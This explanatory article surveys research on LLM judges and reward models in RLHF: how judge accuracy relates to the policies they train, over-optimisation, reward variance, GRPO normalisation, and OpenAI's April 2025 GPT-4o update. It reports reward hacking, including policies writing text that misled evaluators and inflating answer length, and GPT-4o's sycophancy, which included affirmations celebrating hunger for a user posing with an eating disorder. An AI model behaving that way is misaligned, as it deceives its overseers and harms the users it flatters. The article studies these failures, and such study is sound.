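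The policy scores in the table are averages calculated from the team's published results. The chat column covers WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The last column covers five tests of mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy, chat | Policy, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
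| None (starting policy) | – | – | 47.4 | 57.8 |
| 8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 64.1 | 53.7 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 66.8 | 55.4 |
| 14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 65.2 | 55.8 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 69.5 | 57.0 |

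The two trained 8B judges provide the clearest evidence that reasons matter. Their accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the judge that learned from reasons averaged 59.7 across all eight tests, compared with 57.6 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its policy did better only on chat, did worse on everything else, and had a slightly lower overall average than the policy trained with the untrained judge.

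All the overall gains came from chat, where language models grade the responses and may favour the same kinds of response as the judge. Even the best judge did not improve the policy's average on the other five tests.

Lai and colleagues report that a judge's accuracy barely predicts the average score of the policy it trains, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score. The weak result for accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six judges in the table, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.93 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore predicted policy scores fairly well among similar judges, but it did not predict the one run that failed badly.

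Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory reached a similar conclusion in the same month in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the reasons written by HelpSteer3's human annotators into separate points and measured how many of them a judge also found. One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 checked the length of each one, while the smaller o3-mini reached the same verdict by noting that one answer was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji.

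Training a judge on verdicts alone lowered the share of points raised by humans that it also found from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised that share to 37%. Training on verdicts alone also increased the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

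The judge trained on both also produced a better policy, which scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. The judge trained on both was also more accurate on JudgeBench (82.0% compared with 75.7%), so its better reasons may not account for the whole difference.

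### Judges that answer without reasoning

Raychev and colleagues found that, in creative writing, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict mostly trained worse models than judges that didn't. Their gold evaluator, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, labelled pairs of human-written stories, and they used these labels to train judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge gave its verdict immediately and the other reasoned first. The reasoning judges matched the gold evaluator's labels more often at every size.

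The team then trained policies with an online version of DPO. Each policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is discarded. Otherwise, DPO makes the preferred story more likely, and the updated policy writes new stories, so the judge keeps having to compare stories unlike those it was trained on. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories, and they used the gold evaluator's comparisons to give each version of the policy an Elo rating.

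When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at a gold-evaluator rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. A 158-point lead corresponds to winning about 71% of comparisons. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, a drop that means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons under the gold evaluator. Between those two steps, the same policy rose from 1808 to 1971 in separate ratings based on the reasoning judge's own verdicts. A rising rating from the training judge and a falling one from the gold evaluator is the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

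By step 460, even the policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training was better, with a rating of 542. But the ratings fluctuate. At step 450, that policy was rated 414 and the trained judge's policy was rated 577.

Direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings and led by an average of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. In five settings, the 95% confidence interval for the lead was entirely above zero. These intervals account for noise in the comparisons but not for variation between training runs. Policies trained with direct judges also lost less after their peak, dropping an average of 60 points by the end of the run, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

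### Larger judges and earlier checkpoints

Larger judges usually trained better policies, even when the smaller judge was already bigger than the policy. In a tournament covering all the matched settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a direct judge of the same size, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. These ratings can't be compared with the 961 and 803 above because they come from a different set of opponents. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, where the policy peaked at 1507 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1451 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

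Larger policies peaked sooner when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their peak at the end of the run. This fits NVIDIA's observation that more capable policies find a reward model's weaknesses more easily, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish that exploitation caused the earlier decline. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size, but they tested only two policies.

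The most accurate version of a judge was not always the best one for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved seven checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge as it trained, then used each one to train a policy. The judge's accuracy was 59.7% before training, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the step-250 checkpoint produced a better policy than the step-300 one. The policy runs in this experiment were less than half the length of the main ones, so a different checkpoint might be best over a full run.

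### When the reference changes, so does the winner

Raychev and colleagues warn that their experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The direct judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the experiment compares two complete training methods.

The reference is also a learned model. It belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct judges that human readers do not have. The team raised this possibility but did not test it.

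As a check, a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories produced with each kind of judge. It chose the stories produced with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. Those stories won 25 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 14 billion parameters but only 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion, even though the gold evaluator had clearly favoured them at the smaller size.

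High ratings also did not rule out repetition that readers would soon notice. When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's highest-rated policy had the same opening line.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking when they used a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold evaluator. They trained Qwen3 judges to predict its scores for answers to general chat prompts. Every policy trained with a direct judge, whatever the judge's size, eventually got worse gold scores. The gold scores kept rising only for policies trained with reasoning judges that had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning.

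| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Policy's gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. The most successful judge in the table had almost the lowest agreement. However, its success was only apparent. The researchers read the highest-scoring policies' answers and found text that misled the gold evaluator and other language-model judges instead of helping the user.

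The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues found that judges trained this way fail too. In each study, the highest-rated policies came from the judges that most resembled the gold evaluator. These were the direct judges when the evaluator was direct, and the judges that had copied the evaluator's reasoning when it was a reasoning model. Both studies may therefore have partly measured how closely a judge resembled the evaluator rather than the quality of the answers.

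### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The team behind *Nemotron-Cascade* compared scalar reward models, which do not write any reasoning. NVIDIA built them from Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and trained them on 82,000 preference pairs, partly from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Their scores on the first RewardBench rose with size:

| Parameters | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
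| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

NVIDIA then used each of them to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested the results on ArenaHard with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The largest reward model gave the best style-controlled score. With the smallest, the policy earned more reward largely by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially under style control. Answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. On the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark, the policy trained with the largest reward model scored about 3 points higher than the one trained with the smallest, but the difference in code was less than a point.

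RewardBench identified the best model in this series, but the 3-point gap between the largest and smallest did not show that one of them would increase response length. NVIDIA says that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily train the best. The company suggests that above a score of about 90, further gains matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

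NVIDIA made the small reward model safer to use, though not as good as the large one. With only a weak KL penalty, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. Averaging the training loss within each answer before combining answers helps stop long answers from growing longer, and it moved the best checkpoint to step 550. Compressing the rewards in each group into the range from −1 to 1 moved it to step 950.

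| Best checkpoint with the 7B reward model | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Step 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Step 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Between steps 550 and 950, the ordinary score rose by about 2 points while the style-controlled score fell slightly, so the extra training seems to have mainly improved the style of the answers. The 72-billion-parameter reward model did not need the extra techniques. NVIDIA tested this on a different policy, which scored about 90 with or without them.

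### Are generative judges harder to exploit?

*R-Align*, the creative-writing study and *Nemotron-Cascade* all found that accuracy on fixed answers can miss faults that emerge once a policy starts optimising against a judge. They differ on how to choose a judge. Raychev and colleagues and NVIDIA both had more success with larger reward models, but the judge that caused the collapse in *R-Align* was the larger of the two. Lai and colleagues recommend checking a judge's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues usually got better results from judges that gave none. The tasks may explain part of this disagreement, because a judge can look for a definite factual error but may struggle to give reasons for preferring one story to another.

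None of the three studies tests NVIDIA's view that generative judges carry less risk of reward hacking than Bradley–Terry reward models. Two compare generative judges with each other, and *Nemotron-Cascade* compares only scalar models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two types directly in *RRC*. They trained both from the same Llama models on the same HelpSteer3 preferences, although the generative judges also learned from the annotators' written reasons.

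The generative judges ranked answers much more accurately than the scalar reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but this advantage mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the generative judge and 30.5 when trained with the scalar one. With 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 35.8 and 33.2.

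The team blames the way developers turn verdicts into rewards. In the method it tested, the judge compares the policy's answer with one reference answer, and the reward is the judge's probability that the policy's answer is better. Once the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. If four answers all beat the reference, they get nearly the same reward, even if one is far better than the others.

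The team instead compares the policy's answers with one another and scores each by its number of wins, so the same four answers could receive 3, 2, 1 and 0. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4 to 36.4 with the smaller judge and from 35.8 to 38.7 with the larger one. The larger judge's policy reached 41.3 when each answer was compared with several fixed references and each comparison was decided by a majority vote of eight verdicts. The judges were no more accurate on the benchmarks than before, so their accuracy cannot explain the gains. Some of the improvement may come from the extra comparisons, which also slow training.

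NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano outputs helpfulness scores and a ranking, so its rewards do not depend on these probabilities. It may keep more of a generative judge's advantage, but the *RRC* experiments did not test that kind of reward. NVIDIA's later experience with Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests the advantage has limits, since many reward-hacking failures remained even with reasoning judges.

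## Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Lai and colleagues' two judges were almost equally accurate, but training with one of them produced a much worse policy, probably because the policy exploited that judge's mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, training can be extremely slow if the scores of the policy's likely answers are too close together.

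### Order and distance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model gets a pair right whether it scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50, or 0.9 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning also uses the distance between scores, because each answer's push depends on how far its score lies from the policy's average. Razin and colleagues measure this distance by the reward variance:

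$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\right]$$

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompt x, weighted by how often it gives each one.

Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt. One reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them similar scores. Another spreads the scores out but misorders the two answers that the policy is unlikely to give.

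| Answer | Probability | True quality | Compressed scores | Spread scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

In the simplest policy, each answer has an adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. One training step of size 1 changes an answer's logit by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With the spread scores, the average is 0.525, so A's logit rises by 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15.

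| | Compressed scores | Spread scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.00006 | 0.096 |
| Change in A's logit | +0.003 | +0.150 |
| Change in B's logit | −0.001 | −0.113 |
| A's probability after the step | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Gain in average true quality | 0.0006 | 0.037 |

The less accurate reward model improves the policy nearly 60 times as much in one step. Its mistake does almost no harm, because C and D both become slightly rarer, falling to 4.85% and 4.87%.

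A developer could fix the problem in this example by multiplying all the compressed scores by about 40, which would make the two variances roughly equal. Rescaling fails when a reward model separates answers well on some prompts and poorly on others, or when its scores differ widely only for answers that the policy rarely produces.

### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is proportional to the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts and then raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. This applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly.

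The theorem covers policies that generate text one token at a time, as language models do. It assumes bounded rewards, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

For the simpler policies used in the four-answer example, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give its top score to one good answer that the policy already produces reasonably often. They don't conclude that accuracy is undesirable. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, and more accurate ones are usually harder to exploit. In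 best-of-N sampling, where only the order matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores predicted Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results better than their PPO results.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, a worked example and a formal proof, and a reward model gives 1 to the worked example and −1 to everything else. For a policy that writes the worked example 20% of the time, the variance is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a policy that writes it once in a million times, the variance is 0.000004, and training barely changes it. A reward model that favours the proof could teach the second policy quickly and the first slowly, in which case no single ranking of the two reward models would be right for both policies.

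### Perfect accuracy against high variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold evaluator. They relabelled UltraFeedback's pairs with it and trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The five differed in the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy instead of UltraFeedback. The team made a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

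They rescaled each reward model's scores to have the same overall spread across ten answers to each of 500 prompts. The reward variance is therefore roughly the share of that spread that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy choose a better answer.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
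| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team then trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The shrunken ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For about one pass through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, but with longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models.

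Across the six trained or altered reward models, variance correlated with the early gain in quality at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. These negative correlations are partly due to the design, since the team built one of the six models to have perfect accuracy but low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

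In three further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, variance predicted the gain in quality less well, with a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41. Its correlation with the gain in the proxy reward was much higher, at 0.66 to 0.94. High variance helps a policy learn whatever the reward model rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

### Different policies, different best teachers

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in ArmoRM's score for three policies with about a billion parameters each.

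| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each of the three smaller policies had a different best reward model, though the lead for Pythia is within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three and led to the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the RewardBench leader, was best for all three larger policies, and for four of the six policies overall.

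A reward model built from the policy's own model may be better at distinguishing between that policy's answers. This could contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues observed, though neither team tested it.

### Small gaps under GRPO

The theory's main warning appears not to apply to GRPO, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the advantages. In the four-answer example, dividing by the standard deviation would remove most of the compressed model's handicap, giving A an advantage of 0.98 with the compressed scores and 1.21 with the spread ones.

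If reward variance is low because the policy almost never writes the answer that the reward model favours, dividing by the standard deviation does not help. An answer with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in a group of 16. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the update still shrinks towards zero as successes become rare.

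Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three small policies with GRPO. For Pythia, the reward model with the lowest variance did best, and for the fine-tuned Llama, all four reward models performed too similarly to rank. Variance therefore seems to matter less under GRPO, as expected from the arithmetic, but they did not test their shrunken ArmoRM with GRPO.

The same division magnifies small errors. Chang and colleagues calculate the advantage of a successful answer when k of the G answers in a group succeed and the rest fail:

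$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

The formula does not include the gap between the rewards for success and failure. With 16 answers and one success, the successful answer's advantage is √(15 × 15/16) = 3.75, however large or small that gap is.

| Group of 16 answers | Gap in reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 success | 1.0 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
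| 1 success | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.75 |
| 8 successes | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

A reward gap of 1.0 might separate a right answer from 15 wrong ones, while a gap of 0.1 might only mean that the judge gave one wrong answer slightly more partial credit. Dividing rewards by their spread makes the policy learn equally strongly from both.

This was a practical concern for Rufus-Air's search agent. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, awarded partial credit and sometimes graded the same answer differently. Chang and colleagues also selected questions that the policy solved in fewer than half of its attempts, so groups with a single success were common. That may be why the search agent did better without division, although the team compared only one pair of runs. The policy's answers also became random faster with division, with no matching gain in accuracy.

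In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a setting closer to RLHF, training Llama models on general chat prompts with scores from Athene-RM-8B, a scalar reward model. Removing the division helped when they trained on these scores but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. For a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so it is 100 times larger on a prompt with a hundredth of the variance.

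Dividing by the standard deviation can also change what the policy learns when noise is not the main problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. Dividing made the forecasts overconfident, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without dividing.

Removing the division does not always help. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a recommendation model's reward was the share of people who had named an item it listed. Division could give one person's vote the same weight as 40 votes, and one run with division diverged after about 850 steps. The paper treats this as a worst case because a run on another model was stable once the team controlled answer length. Division improved results there. Whether to divide depends on how much of the typical gap within a group reflects a real difference.

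### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Reward variance measures the spread of the scores but doesn't show which wrong scores matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, written partly by the same researchers, sorts reward errors by their effect on training.

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bad answer outscores the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to give the bad answer |
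| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless | Training makes the answer rarer, unless similar answers score well |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless | The answer has almost no weight in the update |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help | The policy moves directly towards better answers |

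The third error is harmful if the underrated answer is the best one. The fourth is harmless only at first, because a rare answer with a high score can become common during a long training run.

The last row is the most surprising. In the earlier example of a letter telling a landlord that a tenant will move out early, suppose the policy writes an excellent letter 5% of the time, a bland but adequate one 50% of the time, and three kinds of bad letter 15% of the time each. The true rewards are 1 for the excellent letter, 0.8 for the bland one and −1 for each bad one, so the average reward is 0.

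The first step raises the excellent letter's logit by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the bland letter's by 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The excellent letter has the higher reward, but it becomes less likely because the bland letter's logit rises so much more. If a reward model wrongly gives the bland letter −1, the average reward falls to −0.9, the excellent letter's logit rises by 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and every other logit falls. In simulations with these probabilities and rewards, the policy stalled on the bland letter under the true reward but moved directly to the excellent letter under the wrong one.

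The helpful error reduces the initial reward variance from 0.82 to 0.19, so a developer who chose the reward with the higher initial variance would pick the true reward, which is slower. It is slower because its variance collapses later in training, once nearly every answer is the bland letter, and a single measurement before training would miss that collapse.

The calculation assumes that learning to write one letter does not affect the others. In a language model, learning to write an adequate letter may also make an excellent one more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a mediocre answer need not hinder the policy when it is similar to an excellent one, and that rewarding it may even be necessary when the two are extremely similar.

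The team found a related effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on prompts with two checkable constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, a policy given half a point for each could learn to meet only the easier one. A policy rewarded only for meeting both could learn both, but in about half of those runs it learned neither.

### Harm-aware accuracy

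Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as an error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a version that ignores errors likely to be harmless. An item counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{r(x, y^+),\ \bar r(x)\}$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, the y⁻ are the rejected ones, and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from ten answers. Suppose that the preferred answer scores 0.4 and the rejected one 0.6. If the policy averages 0.9, the item counts as correct, because training would discourage both answers. If the policy averages 0.5, the item counts as an error, because training would encourage the rejected answer. The measure can be too generous. In the first case, the preferred answer might be excellent, and the reward model would still get full credit for discouraging it.

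The team trained four policies with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in quality, calculated from the published results.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
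| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts better than standard accuracy for the two Llama policies, but about equally well for the other two. None of the correlations is statistically significant, which would require a correlation of about 0.56 with 13 reward models. For Qwen3, the two measures are almost identical because few rejected answers scored below the untrained policy's average. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Both measures predicted considerably worse when the team calculated them on RewardBench 2's prompts instead of the training prompts.

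Individual reward models show how much the policy matters. The table gives the gain in ArmoRM's score, which is comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 39.0 | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

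InternLM2-1.8B was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo but badly damaged two other policies. After training with it, the smaller Llama won only 0.9% of comparisons with its untrained self, as judged by a GPT model. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, since InternLM2-1.8B scored 85.0% for that policy, a middling score among the 13.

RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the three but beat the benchmark's leader on three of the four policies. This result partly depends on the gold evaluator. For the smaller Llama, RM-Gemma-2B ranked third of 13 with ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. With the Skywork model as the evaluator instead, it ranked twelfth, and other Skywork models took the top five places.

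## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or that person's interests.

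OpenAI explained the incident briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, as the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

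Besides flattering users, the model encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a user who planned to sell ice over the internet by supplying water for customers to refreeze. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI does not say in its two accounts how often the model gave such answers.

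### How an added reward changes the winner

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

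The company has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine three rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + w_3 r_3(x,y)$$

Suppose a user asks about a plan to leave a steady job and put their savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer points out the problems, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward, 0.4 on a thumbs reward and 0.3 on a reward for a warm tone. The flattering answer scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 on the same three rewards. The scores and the warmth reward are invented for this example.

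| Weights (primary, thumbs, warmth) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The candid answer still scores higher when the developer adds either new reward alone, but scores lower with both. This can happen at OpenAI because the company often tests small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update also included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

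A reward's influence depends on both its weight and the gap between the scores it gives the two answers. In the last row, the primary reward scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, which becomes 0.12 after weighting. The other two rewards each score the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and together they contribute 0.20 despite their smaller weights.

Once flattering answers get more reward, training makes them more common, and the policy can then produce even more flattering ones. Similarly, in the HelpSteer3 runs, a slight preference for longer answers led a policy to triple their length.

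### What a thumbs-up measures

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own questions, often before they can know whether the advice was good. The ratings contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but they also reflect how pleasant the answer was to read.

Later experiments suggest that people do reward agreement. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

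In a second article, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), Lee summarises a study of 2,405 people published in *Science*. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that model more. Both studies concern personal conflicts, where people especially welcome approval, so the effect may be weaker for questions about code or tax forms.

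### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results for the update. A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Sycophancy is also discouraged in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

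The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore look like an improvement. Usage figures and side-by-side choices, which OpenAI also considers, may have the same bias.

The only warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the model, but later said this was the wrong decision.

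### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knows what it changed, when it released the model and what its tests showed, but it is less certain about the cause. In its May account, a week after the release, it gives an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". It "believes" that the primary reward lost influence and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

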